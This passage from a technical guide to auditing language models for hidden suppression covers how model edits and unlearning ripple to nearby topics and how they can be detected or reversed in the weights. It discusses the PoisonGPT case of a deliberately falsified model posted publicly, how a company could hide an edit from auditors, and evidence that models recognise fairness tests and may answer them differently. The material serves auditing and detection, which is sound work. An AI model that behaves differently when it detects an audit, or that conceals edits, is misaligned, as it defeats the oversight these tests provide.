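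Suslik and colleagues also asked the questions in multiple-choice form, which tests whether a model recognises an answer it may not produce by itself. The projected model chose correctly 43.8% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the model with noise. Recognition fell by about 64% after a correction for guessing among four options, while open answers fell by about 77%. A model that recognises facts about a group but rarely volunteers them may therefore have been edited, but the difference between recognition and open answers is small, and unedited models show some of it too.

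Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how the damage fades with distance from the erased topic. If U(θ, c) is the original model's accuracy on topic c, U(θ′, c) is the edited model's and x is a distance from the target, they define the ripple effect as

R(x) = average of U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c) over all topics c at distance x

Researchers took 584 topics from a test of dangerous biological knowledge, found related Wikipedia articles for each and generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions. For the anthrax attacks of 2001, the nearest article was on the weaponisation of anthrax, and the seventh nearest was on a data leak at the genetics company 23andMe. All eight erasure methods tested on Llama 3 8B reduced accuracy most on topics close to the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered on more distant topics. The curve of accuracy against distance differed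 between methods, but each method's curve was almost identical in three other models. Earlier evaluations of the same methods had reported minimal losses on general knowledge.

Performance fell much less on differently worded questions about the same topic than on the original test questions. This suggests that some methods suppress particular phrasings rather than the underlying knowledge. ROME's edits, by contrast, also worked on paraphrases, so an auditor should vary the wording without assuming that the effect will persist.

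A paired audit can also understate the loss of a topic if the edit reduces accuracy on similar topics. In Gemma 2 2B, the smaller model that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, ELM left 15% of the original accuracy on the target and 54% on similar topics. If the Tolari are the target and the Verani are a similar topic, the audit will show a gap of 39 points, although accuracy on the Tolari has fallen by 85 points. An auditor could add a third version of each prompt about a less similar subject, such as a sports club, to check whether accuracy has fallen for both communities.

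An edit can also affect facts that seem unrelated to it. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes effects on other facts about the same subject from effects on seemingly unrelated facts whose internal representations are close to that of the edited fact. It predicts the effects on seemingly unrelated facts by comparing activations, which requires a copy of the model. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that tests built from facts related to the edit cannot reveal which other facts it has unexpectedly corrupted. A black-box auditor would have to find those by asking many questions.

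### How much the missing gate helps

Gated steering can leave off-topic answers unchanged, but a projection has no threshold and changes the output whenever Wz has any component along r. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost every vector has a small component along r. The edit therefore leaves some trace on practically every prompt, but the results for general knowledge suggest that the trace can be too small to find in text alone.

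Edits to individual neurons affect unrelated text even less. A feed-forward network's output is the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ is the activity of neuron i and vᵢ is the vector it contributes. PISCES, a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, changes some of the vᵢ. If those neurons are inactive (aᵢ = 0) while the model writes a recipe, the changes don't affect the recipe. For this reason, they describe their edits as active only when the topic comes up. In practice, many neurons are nearly inactive rather than fully inactive, so the edits can still have a small effect.

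A company could also build an exact gate from permanent weights. Suslik and colleagues introduced EMBER, which removes topic features from the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. It changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each topic. If a model does not reuse the embeddings to score output tokens, its computation stays exactly the same on any text that contains none of the edited tokens. With EMBER alone, Llama 3.1 8B still had 35.8% accuracy on open questions about the topic. EMBER therefore suppresses less than the other edits, but an off-topic audit could not detect it.

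*WAQS* (2026) describes another way to make permanent edits more selective. Ordinary edits add or remove one direction regardless of the input, whereas the correction that WAQS folds into the weights depends on the current activations. This correction is affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), so it can be small on other topics but cannot be exactly zero across a whole range of inputs.

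### An edited model in public

The clearest documented case of an edited model in public circulation is a demonstration by the company Mithril Security. In 2023 it used ROME to edit GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. It uploaded the result to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under a repository name that closely resembled the original's. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the model behaved normally most of the time but named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The history of Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B* (2023), a copy under the company's own name, dates the upload to 2 July.

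*PoisonGPT*, the blog post in which Mithril Security revealed the edit, argued that safety benchmarks would not catch such a model because an edit can change one fact and leave the scores intact. Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-J support this. ROME lowered the score on similar subjects from 83.0% to 78.9%, and a general benchmark contains few questions about subjects similar to that of any one fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company admitted the edit. The case shows that an edited model can reach the public, but it involved an inserted falsehood rather than a suppressed group.

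### Finding an edit in the weights

Someone with the weights can search for the edit itself. A projection is easy to find if the original is also available, because

W′ − W = −r(rᵀW)

The difference between the original and edited matrices has rank one, and its only output direction is r. An auditor without the original can still look for a direction r where rᵀW′ = 0, which means the edited matrix produces no output along r. Finding the same direction missing in many layers would be strong evidence of an edit. A company could avoid the exact zero by weakening the concept instead of removing it.

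Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, looked for ROME edits without the original matrix or any knowledge of the edited fact. They put 600 edited matrices into the model one at a time and trained only the other weights of the same layer to make the model output the answer each edit had inserted. On new edits, accuracy ranged from 91% in Qwen 2.5 7B to 99% in GPT-2 XL. For kinds of fact absent from training, it ranged from 87% to nearly 100%. The method is trained to recover an inserted answer, so it may not work on an edit that only makes a group less prominent.

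The same researchers also reversed edits. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. A ROME edit tends to show up in the largest pieces, so they deleted up to 15 of these and checked whether the model's next token matched the one it gave before the edit. At the best setting, it matched for 94.5% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The deletions also changed the output on unrelated text more when the matrix had been edited. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations across the settings after an edit and 1.37 without one, but the difference was smaller in Llama 3, which gave 1.84 and 1.36.

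Broader changes need a different approach. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted a base model's weights from those of a further-trained version and took the strongest directions of the difference in each layer. They recorded the normal range of alignment between activations and these directions, then flagged any prompt whose activations fell outside it. This method does not require the auditor to guess the topic. When the researchers ran a large collection of ordinary chats through a model trained to forget Harry Potter, many of the prompts with the most extreme alignment were about the books.

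In a controlled test, the method flagged 91% of answers to Harry Potter questions in that model and 95% of answers to harmful requests in a model trained to block them. In Zephyr-RMU, which had unlearned dangerous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36% of answers to biology questions. False alarms stayed below 2%.

Removing the flagged directions from the activations restored some of the lost knowledge. Unlearning had cut Zephyr-RMU's biology accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2%, and the intervention raised it to 56.2%, recovering 77% of the loss. For cybersecurity, it recovered 39%. These results required a loose threshold that flagged 8.5% of ordinary prompts. After the intervention, the Harry Potter model mentioned the series again but attributed it to R. L. Stine and placed one of its creatures on an invented planet.

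All three models had received further training, so these rates may not apply to a small edit. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method without the base model, and detection ranged from perfect to almost random. A company could evade the comparison by shuffling the order of the model's internal dimensions, though the unusually large weight difference would reveal that something had happened.

Retraining can help show whether a model lost its knowledge or never had it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained edited models on text about the erased topic, from which they had removed every passage that answered a test question. The last column of their table shows that the old knowledge returned almost completely after four of the five editing methods. A model that had never learned the answers could not have recovered them from that text. This test is less useful for newer edits, because less of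 the knowledge returns. When Suslik and colleagues added EMBER to the projection, Llama's accuracy after retraining was 35%, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods.

An auditor who finds an edit in a model's weights still has to test whether it affects the answers, because further training can reverse an edit's effect while leaving the edit almost intact. Glass and colleagues trained their edited models further on ordinary data, which undid less than 1% of the change to the weights in every run. In one model, SOLAR 10.7B, the edit had cut refusals from 60% to 4%, but one kind of further training brought them back to 62%.

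## A name-swap audit of five models in 2026

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report a paired audit of a kind any outsider could run. They sent five models 40,726 requests in hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They were testing for ordinary demographic bias, not suppression, and found no gap that survived correction for multiple tests. They also calculated the smallest gap their audit could have detected, which auditors need to know about their own audits before clearing a model.

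The study grew out of a claim that question format can change the racial gaps measured in a model's answers. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on 600 requests for charitable aid. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants received 0.09 points more than White claimants. When the same models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below White claimants, and there was no clear gap between Black and White claimants. If the format can reverse the direction of a gap, auditors using different formats could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

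### Three formats and four kinds of bundle

Vohra and Ravikiran started from 12 nameless profiles per domain that Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) published in *AgentFairBench*: résumés, credit files and descriptions of emergency patients. They put each profile under 40 names, five for each combination of gender and race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian), which made 480 applications per domain. Five models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged them in three formats:

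- **Rate:** the model scores one application from 1 to 5.
- **Decide:** the model answers yes or no to shortlisting an applicant, approving credit or escalating a patient to urgent care.
- **Rank:** the model puts four applications in order of priority, with ties allowed.

The models returned only numbers. The researchers call each set of four applications a bundle. For each domain, they built 150 bundles of each of the following kinds.

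| Bundle | Applications | What differs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Four copies of one profile | The race that the name suggests | Compares the races directly |
| Irrelevant detail | Four copies of one profile | A hobby or neighbourhood | Checks whether models treat race differently from other details |
| Disguised | Four profiles of different quality | Race and quality | Measures a racial gap without making the test obvious |
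| Placebo | Four profiles of different quality | Quality only, with all names from one group | Shows how large a gap the design produces by chance |

In a disguised bundle no two candidates have the same profile, so the comparison works only across many bundles. A simpler case has two candidates and ten bundles. In five bundles the strong application has a Black name and the weak one a White name, and in the other five the names are swapped. A model that ignores names always puts the strong application first, so both groups have an average rank of 1.5. If the model ranks the stronger Black candidate second in one bundle, the average rank becomes 1.6 for Black candidates and 1.4 for White candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran balanced four races, four levels of quality and four positions in the list in the same way.

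### The gaps in hiring, lending and triage

The 36 planned comparisons covered three domains, three formats and four contrasts: Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White applicants, and women against men. No comparison was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which the researchers applied because so many tests are likely to produce some false positives. The correction limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

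In their main test, the gap between Black and White job applicants changed by 0.01 standard deviations between rating and ranking, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The interval includes a reversal of the size Lukk reported, so the result is largely inconclusive.

The ratings are more informative. Black applicants scored 0.047 points above White applicants in hiring and 0.045 points above them in lending, about half of Lukk's figure, and the gap in triage was close to zero. The lending result has a p-value of about 0.0025 on its own, but it fails the correction for multiple tests, which requires about 0.0014 when only one of 36 results is that small. Because each added test makes the threshold stricter, an auditor who suspects suppression of one group should name that group in advance instead of testing dozens.

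Vohra and Ravikiran switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever the service allowed it. When they switched it on for two models, the hiring gap in those models fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. A company's own product may run with reasoning on, so an auditor should test the settings users get.

### How small a gap the audit could detect

A finding of no gap means little without the minimum detectable effects, which the table gives at 80% power.

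| Outcome | Minimum detectable effect | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.064 points | 0.05 |
| Rating, lending | 0.042 points | 0.04 |
| Rating, triage | 0.026 points | 0.02 |
| Ranking, hiring | 0.251 positions | 0.22 |
| Ranking, hiring, with extra bundles | 0.074 positions | 0.07 |
| Ranking, lending | 0.132 positions | 0.12 |
| Ranking, triage | 0.232 positions | 0.21 |
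| Yes-or-no decision, hiring | 0.467 percentage points | 0.01 |

The original ranking test in hiring was much too small. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate, was 0.090 positions. If the models had placed Black applicants 0.067 positions lower, the test would have detected this only about one time in nine. The researchers disclose that they decided to add 600 bundles after seeing the first result. With these added, the estimated gap was 0.008 positions, with an interval from −0.044 to 0.060.

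An equivalence test turns such an estimate into a positive statement. An ordinary test assumes that there is no gap and looks for evidence against that assumption, so a failure to find evidence proves nothing. An equivalence test assumes that the gap is at least as large as some margin δ, in one direction or the other, and looks for evidence against that. At the 5% level, the test succeeds when

|d| + 1.645 · SE < δ

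where d is the estimated gap and SE is its standard error. For the extended ranking test, 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052, which is below the margin of 0.067 that Vohra and Ravikiran took from Lukk's result. They can therefore rule out a ranking gap of that size in hiring. For hiring ratings, the bound was 0.084 points against a margin of 0.090, so the true gap may well be above zero but is probably smaller than the one Lukk found. In lending and triage, the ranking tests could not reliably detect a gap of 0.067 positions, and one may exist there.

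An auditor looking for suppression has no published effect to use as a margin and must decide what size of gap would matter. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, show how much this choice affects the conclusion. They asked models whether to offer opioids to patients who differed only in race and sex. On a set of 50 cases, they made 238 comparisons with a White man, of which 229 passed the equivalence test with a margin of ten percentage points but only 170 passed with a margin of five.

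Vohra and Ravikiran checked the analysis more directly with planted controls. They added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and estimated them as if they were real.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the size of the planted disparity, but the intervals for the two smallest include zero. This study and Lukk's differ on effects of about that size, so the equivalence tests are better evidence about those effects than the planted controls are.

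Planting a disparity in the rankings tests the audit's statistics but not its prompts. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, changed the prompts instead. Three AI systems chose remedies for consumer complaints that Priest had rewritten in different styles, such as those of older or less educated writers. Priest also edited facts, for example by adding a documented bank error that cost the customer money. Changing the facts moved the decisions 49 to 387 times as much as the largest gap between styles, so the systems were clearly responding to the content of the complaints. A suppression auditor could go further by installing a gated steering vector in an open model and checking whether the audit's prompts activate it.

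### Effects that came from the audit itself

An application's position in the list mattered about as much as the name on it. Candidates who came first in a disguised bundle gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on ranking was 0.049. The interval for the difference between these two figures includes zero. An auditor who always listed the Verani application before the Tolari one could mistake a preference for the first position for suppression.

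Vohra and Ravikiran also got a misleading result when they checked the effect of wording by rewording the instructions for some of the hiring applications. With one new wording, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants. The cause was the schedule that matched names to profiles. Names and profiles repeated in step, so Black names landed on weaker profiles, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, while White names landed on profiles that averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the effect of the wording on the same profiles, the gap shrank to −0.01. The full set of applications did not have this flaw because every profile appeared under every name.

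A single unusual name can also create a false finding. In Young and Matthews's study, Gemma 3 12B rated other patients' pain 0.133 points higher on average than that of a White man called Greg Baker. Compared with another White man, Todd Walsh, the difference was 0.010. If the audit had used only Greg Baker, the model would have appeared to rate White men's pain lower than everyone else's. The researchers did not test this difference formally, but it is a good reason to use several names per group.

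In the same study, changing the patient's identity altered an answer only slightly more often than resending the identical prompt with a new random seed, by a median of half a percentage point. Both sides of such a comparison must use the same number of repeats, because six random numbers usually spread further apart than two. Morla and colleagues showed that comparing the spread across six groups with the difference between two repeat runs makes the spread look about 2.25 times as large as the noise even when there is no disparity.

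Averages can hide this instability. Priest found that the share of complaints that received money differed between groups by at most half a percentage point, but the decision on money changed 2.6% to 6.3% of the time when the same complaint was written in a different style. Most of these changes cancelled out across the group.

### Do the models recognise the test?

The models gave all four candidates the same rank in every transparent bundle. Lukk had found something similar when asking models to divide $10,000 among claimants. The median model split the money equally every time when the requests differed only in names that suggested race, but only 2% of the time when their content differed too. That change in content also raised the average gap between White and other claimants from $36 to $121.

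Lukk suggests that models may recognise an audit and give the socially acceptable answer, though equal treatment is also the right response to identical requests. The models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical requests gave different reasons for the claimant's need. This supports Lukk's explanation, but the reason for someone's need is relevant to a decision about aid. Vohra and Ravikiran's bundles with an irrelevant hobby or neighbourhood are a fairer comparison, and the models tied all of those too. The ties therefore do not depend on race, and they do not show how a model would treat candidates who are not identical.

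To measure recognition, the researchers opened a new session, showed each model a request it had received earlier, and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from five options, including a test of fairness or demographic bias. In the other, it answered in its own words.

| Bundle | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Described a fairness test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 100% | 89% |
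| Irrelevant detail | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo | 74% | 5% |

Placebo bundles contain no demographic comparison, so the 74% must largely reflect the option being offered. Answers to the open question suggest that disguise works very well, but the researchers sorted them with an unvalidated keyword rule. Both versions record a model's description of a prompt after it has answered, which may differ from what influenced the answer. Tests that use the model's activations, covered in a later section, can examine this more directly.

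Recognition of the audit matters more when a company wants to hide something, because the company might try to keep a steering gate closed on prompts that resemble an audit. Disguising the prompts would make that harder.

### Why other audits found gaps

Lukk's result may depend partly on forcing models to choose. The aid benchmark did not allow ties, but some models still gave every claimant the same rank, in 6.8% of the bundles that varied only race. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, so they did not test a forced ranking in hiring. When they ran Lukk's original requests on their five models, both gaps were in the same direction as before (0.193 points for ratings and −0.064 positions for rankings), but both intervals included zero.

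Models also differ from one another. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models a yes-or-no question about 24,024 pairs of résumés each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names in 953 of the discordant pairs and Black names in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. No later model significantly favoured White names, and Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points. Qwen3.5-397B, which Vohra and Ravikiran also tested, favoured Black names by 1.04 points, whereas the five models in their study had a pooled gap of only 0.2 points. The studies do not necessarily conflict, because they used different prompts and a pooled figure can obscure one model's behaviour. An auditor who suspects one company should make the sample large enough to test that company's model alone.

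The choice of cases may matter even more. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models assign one of five priority levels to emergency calls. Adding a detail about someone's race, religion or sex moved the average priority by 0.015 levels for violence in progress and by 0.207 levels for ambiguous calls, such as a report of loitering. These averages leave out the direction of the change, so random variation inflates them, but the difference between them is large. The direction depended on the scene. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about an abandoned bag but lowered that of a call about loitering near a monument.

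Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 profiles per domain. If most of the résumés were clearly good or clearly bad, a name was unlikely to change a yes to a no. That may explain how they detected a gap of under half a percentage point with 480 applications per model. An audit for suppression should use pairs of applications that are close to the line between acceptance and rejection.

Young and Matthews found another way an audit can hide a gap. In their pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. The researchers replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour, then tested 24 configurations of 17 models. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant after correction within one model's results, and all six favoured Black patients,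 by at most 0.17 points on a ten-point pain scale. The opioid results were less precise, and on a smaller set of six cases the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

### Prompts that could open a gate

Ranking is a poor format for finding gated steering. A disguised bundle contains one candidate of each race, so a gate that responds to any one race could open on every bundle and affect the whole answer. If the vector makes answers colder or less favourable in general, it hurts all four candidates and may leave their order unchanged. Separate prompts for the Verani and Tolari applications avoid this problem. An auditor using rankings could instead compare bundles that include a Tolari candidate with bundles that do not.

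Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that names are also a weak signal. However, explicit labels can change a model's behaviour for reasons other than suppression. Young and Matthews found that 15 of 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than White patients' when the prompt stated race, compared with 12 of 17 when only a name suggested it. Testing both kinds of prompt would show whether a gap depends on the explicit label.

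### Omission, length and refusal

Most of these audits could not have detected the subtler forms of suppression, because they either did not let the model write anything or did not score what it wrote.

| Audit | What the model returns | Treatment of omission and length | Treatment of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Numbers | No text to score | Counted among unreadable answers, 0.4% of requests |
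| Lukk | Numbers | No text to score | None occurred |
| Gao and colleagues | "Yes" or "no" | No text to score | Excluded, along with other unreadable answers |
| Guey and colleagues | One of five labels | No text to score | Reported separately |
| Young and Matthews | Ratings, choices and a one-sentence reason | Reasons stored but not analysed | Counted among invalid answers and compared across identities |

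A steered model might give the Tolari application the same score as the Verani one while leaving the audited accounts out of its assessment. An auditor can look for this by asking for a short written assessment before the score, then recording the assessment's length and which facts from the application it mentions.

Some audits count refusals. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models (2025)* swaps the group named in a prompt and compares refusal rates across gender, religion and nationality. *Dialect vs Demographics (2026)* also counts soft refusals, in which a model asks for clarification instead of answering, and finds them mostly in responses to prompts that state the user's identity.

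Many audits discard refusals before scoring. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) measured what this leaves out. They asked three models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, for example as possible tenants or co-workers. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, and the other two models refused none. The researchers gave the refusals to seven automatic bias-detection tools, and none identified the disparity. Polite refusals contain no offensive language, and each tool judged one answer at a time, so the tools could not detect that one group received more refusals. With one word-list tool, including the refusals reduced the measured gap between the nationalities from a ratio of 2.16 to 1.95.

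Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group, with a separate category for answers that begin with a disclaimer. Refusals can be miscounted. In a second set of prompts, about decisions such as housing assistance, Llama refused North Korean cases 1.76 times as often as American ones. The researchers first calculated a ratio of 1.15 because their search missed 20 refusals in which Llama wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe.

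## A worked example: how many pairs an audit needs

Before sending any prompts, an auditor can calculate how many pairs the audit needs. Suppose the auditor suspects that a model refuses or leaves things out more often for grant applications about the Tolari than for those about the Verani, both invented communities from earlier sections. The auditor writes applications from many organisations, such as a choir, a clinic and a football club, and makes a Tolari and a Verani version of each. The model assesses each version once, in a separate session. The auditor marks an assessment as incomplete if the model refuses the task or omits any of three facts chosen in advance, such as the audited accounts.

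Good pairs are hard to write. In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) describe a protocol for testing how models treat Iraqi communities, which includes pairs of requests that differ only in the group they name. A reviewer reads each request with the group removed and must be certain that a well-behaved model would answer it. In the first review, the lead reviewer found faults in 24 of 25 draft templates. Three contained instructions to do what the researchers wanted to observe, such as to write "with the same depth and style". The researchers have not yet run the protocol on a model.

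### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose 155 pairs give these results.

| | Verani assessment complete | Verani assessment incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Tolari assessment complete | 100 | 8 |
| Tolari assessment incomplete | 23 | 24 |

The model wrote incomplete assessments for 47 Tolari applications and 32 Verani ones, a gap of 9.7 percentage points. Only the 31 discordant pairs, in which one assessment was complete and the other was not, show which community fares worse.

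McNemar's test checks whether the discordant pairs split more unevenly than chance would explain. If the community makes no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the Tolari assessment is incomplete and c the number in which only the Verani one is. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (23 − 8)² / 31 = 7.3

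When the model treats both communities alike, this number exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore report a difference at the 5% level.

The 3.84 threshold is an approximation, so with few discordant pairs it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. A fair coin tossed 31 times gives a split at least as uneven as 23 to 8 about 1.1% of the time. A split of 21 to 10 would be significant at the 5% level under the approximate test but not under the exact one, which gives a probability of 7%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports the same disagreement on a public leaderboard, where the approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 for the gap between two models and the exact test gave 0.054.

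### From the size of the gap to the number of pairs

Let d be the share of discordant pairs and δ the difference between the two rates of incomplete assessments. Score each pair +1 if only the Tolari assessment is incomplete, −1 if only the Verani one is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is δ and the average squared score is d, so the variance is d − δ². If δ = 0, the variance is d.

The test reports a gap when the average score is more than z_α standard errors from zero, where z_α is 1.96 for a 5% two-sided error rate. To detect a true gap 80% of the time, this threshold must lie z_β = 0.84 standard errors below δ:

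z_α√(d/n) = δ − z_β√((d − δ²)/n)

Solving for the number of pairs n gives

n = [z_α√d + z_β√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

| Share of discordant pairs (d) | Pairs for δ = 0.10 | Pairs for δ = 0.05 | Pairs for δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 77 | 312 | 1,960 |
| 0.20 | 155 | 626 | 3,923 |
| 0.40 | 312 | 1,254 | 7,847 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. If the gap stays the same, doubling the share of discordant pairs roughly doubles the number needed, because the extra disagreements are random and make the gap harder to detect.

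With d = 0.20 and δ = 0.10, the auditor should expect 31 discordant pairs that split three to one. Alseelawi and Aljumaily similarly calculate that the exact test needs about 30 discordant pairs to detect a three-to-one split. They increased their own refusal test from 30 pairs to 50, but if 30% of the 50 are discordant, the test can reliably detect only splits of about 84 to 16 or more uneven.

Gaps in real models can be much smaller than ten points. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the affected party. Refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between countries on the American and Chinese sides. If a fifth of the pairs were discordant, an auditor would need about 5,400 pairs to detect a gap of that size in one model. The *PowerBench*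 comparison used 384 pairs per model for each type of request.

Martorell and colleagues could pool 24 models, but pooling can hide a bias when models lean in opposite directions. They therefore also calculated the absolute value of (b − c)/(b + c) for each model. On requests that shift power, this figure averaged 0.14 more than chance would produce. When they swapped two neutral countries, the excess was about zero, which suggests that the method does not itself create a bias.

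A small gap is easier to detect if the model's answers rarely change. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had a gap of 2.12 points, and 5.8% of its pairs were discordant. By the formula, detecting that gap takes about 1,010 pairs, compared with about 3,500 if a fifth of the pairs had been discordant. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about tests of video models. A gain of 3.0 points was better evidence than a gain of 3.5 points from the same number of questions, because fewer answers had changed.

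The auditor has to estimate d from a small pilot. Clinical researchers, who use McNemar's test to compare treatments, can correct a bad estimate partway through a study. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) keeps the target gap fixed and revises the sample size at an interim point. An auditor could count the discordant pairs at that point, without looking at which community did worse, and then recalculate n.

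Standard sample-size calculators can underestimate the number of pairs an audit needs. Kotawala tried five on a comparison that needed 1,028 pairs. Three gave 515 when the user applied a common adjustment for paired data, because the adjustment counts the variance of only one side of the pair.

### The cost of not knowing the target

The calculation so far assumes that the auditor suspects the Tolari. An auditor with no suspect might test 100 topics, each against a suitable comparison. At a 5% false positive rate, about five would look suppressed by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each topic is tested at 0.05%. That raises z_α from 1.96 to 3.48, and the number of pairs needed to detect a ten-point gap rises from 155 to about 370 per topic, or 37,000 in all.

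Żatuchin (2026) assumes in *The Dice Roll Method* that commercial models cost half a cent per prompt. At that price, sending the 74,000 prompts would cost $370. Writing the pairs and scoring the answers would cost far more. Alseelawi and Aljumaily estimate that having two people rate 7,200 answers would take 576 hours.

Screening in two stages reduces the total from 37,000 pairs to about 16,600. In the first stage, the auditor sends 129 pairs per topic and keeps every topic that does worse than its comparison by a margin that a fairly treated topic would exceed 10% of the time. A topic with a ten-point gap passes 90% of the time, and about ten of the other 99 pass by chance. In the second stage, the auditor writes about 335 pairs for each of the 11 or so remaining topics and applies the Bonferroni correction to those tests only. These pairs must be new because some topics passed the first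 stage by luck. A topic with a ten-point gap passes both stages 81% of the time.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Vohra and Ravikiran used in their name-swap audit, is less strict when the model suppresses several topics. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 × 1/100, the second with 0.05 × 2/100 and so on, and finds the last one below its threshold. That result and all those ranked before it count as significant. If the model suppresses one topic, the threshold is about the same as with Bonferroni. If it suppresses ten and eight reach significance, the threshold rises to 0.4% and about 274 pairs per topic are enough. But up to about one in twenty flagged topics may be a false alarm, which is acceptable for a shortlist but not for a public accusation.

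An auditor can also use fewer prompts by choosing each one based on earlier answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) does this with a small model that imitates the audited model. In a test on a commercial model that assessed biographies, the estimates were unstable for the first 100 to 120 queries, probably because the two models differed too much. Suppression that appears on only one topic would be hard for the small model to imitate until the auditor had found it.

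An auditor cannot validly use fewer pairs by stopping as soon as the result looks significant, because each check adds another chance of a false positive. Some tests remain valid under constant checking, but in Kotawala's analysis of a large leaderboard they roughly doubled the number of questions required.

A broad screen will also find real gaps that nobody created on purpose. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* reports that when harmful requests named a nationality, models refused least for Americans, Canadians and the French, while Mexicans were always among the three groups with the most refusals. An auditor who compared Mexicans with Canadians might detect this gap and mistake it for deliberate suppression.

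### Suppression that works only part of the time

A gated steering vector has no effect when its gate fails to detect the target. If the gate fires in only half of the pairs, the average gap halves and the audit needs roughly four times as many pairs. The exact increase depends on whether the share of discordant pairs also falls. The last column below assumes that 10% of pairs are discordant by chance and that full suppression adds another 10%, all of them against the Tolari.

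| Share of pairs in which suppression fires | Average gap | Pairs needed if d stays at 0.20 | Pairs needed if d falls too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10 | 155 | 155 |
| Four fifths | 0.08 | 243 | 219 |
| Half | 0.05 | 626 | 469 |
| A quarter | 0.025 | 2,510 | 1,568 |

Lee and colleagues' gate missed about one in five targeted prompts, which corresponds to the second row. If an auditor's prompts mention the group only in passing, the third or fourth row may apply.

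Scoring errors shrink the gap in the same way, and they also add random disagreements. Suppose an automatic judge mislabels one assessment in ten, whichever community it concerns. The measured gap falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but the share of discordant pairs rises from 0.20 to 0.31, so the auditor needs about 376 pairs instead of 155. This error rate is realistic, since the language model that Martorell and colleagues used to identify refusals agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of 60 test answers. A careful scoring rule could therefore save the auditor more work than a better statistical test.

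### Why repeating a prompt does not replace writing new ones

An auditor who runs short of applications might send the same ones several times. The model samples its answers at random, so each repeat adds some information, but usually less than a new application would. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) · ICC

Here k is the number of times the auditor sends each pair. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in the paired scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between repeats. It is 1 if every repeat of a pair gives the same result, and 0 if the results of repeats vary as much as those of different applications. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent pairs.

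Suppose the auditor writes 31 applications and sends each pair five times, which makes 155 results.

| ICC | Design effect | Independent pairs that 155 results are worth | Most that 31 applications can ever be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 111 | 310 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 70 | 103 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 52 | 62 |

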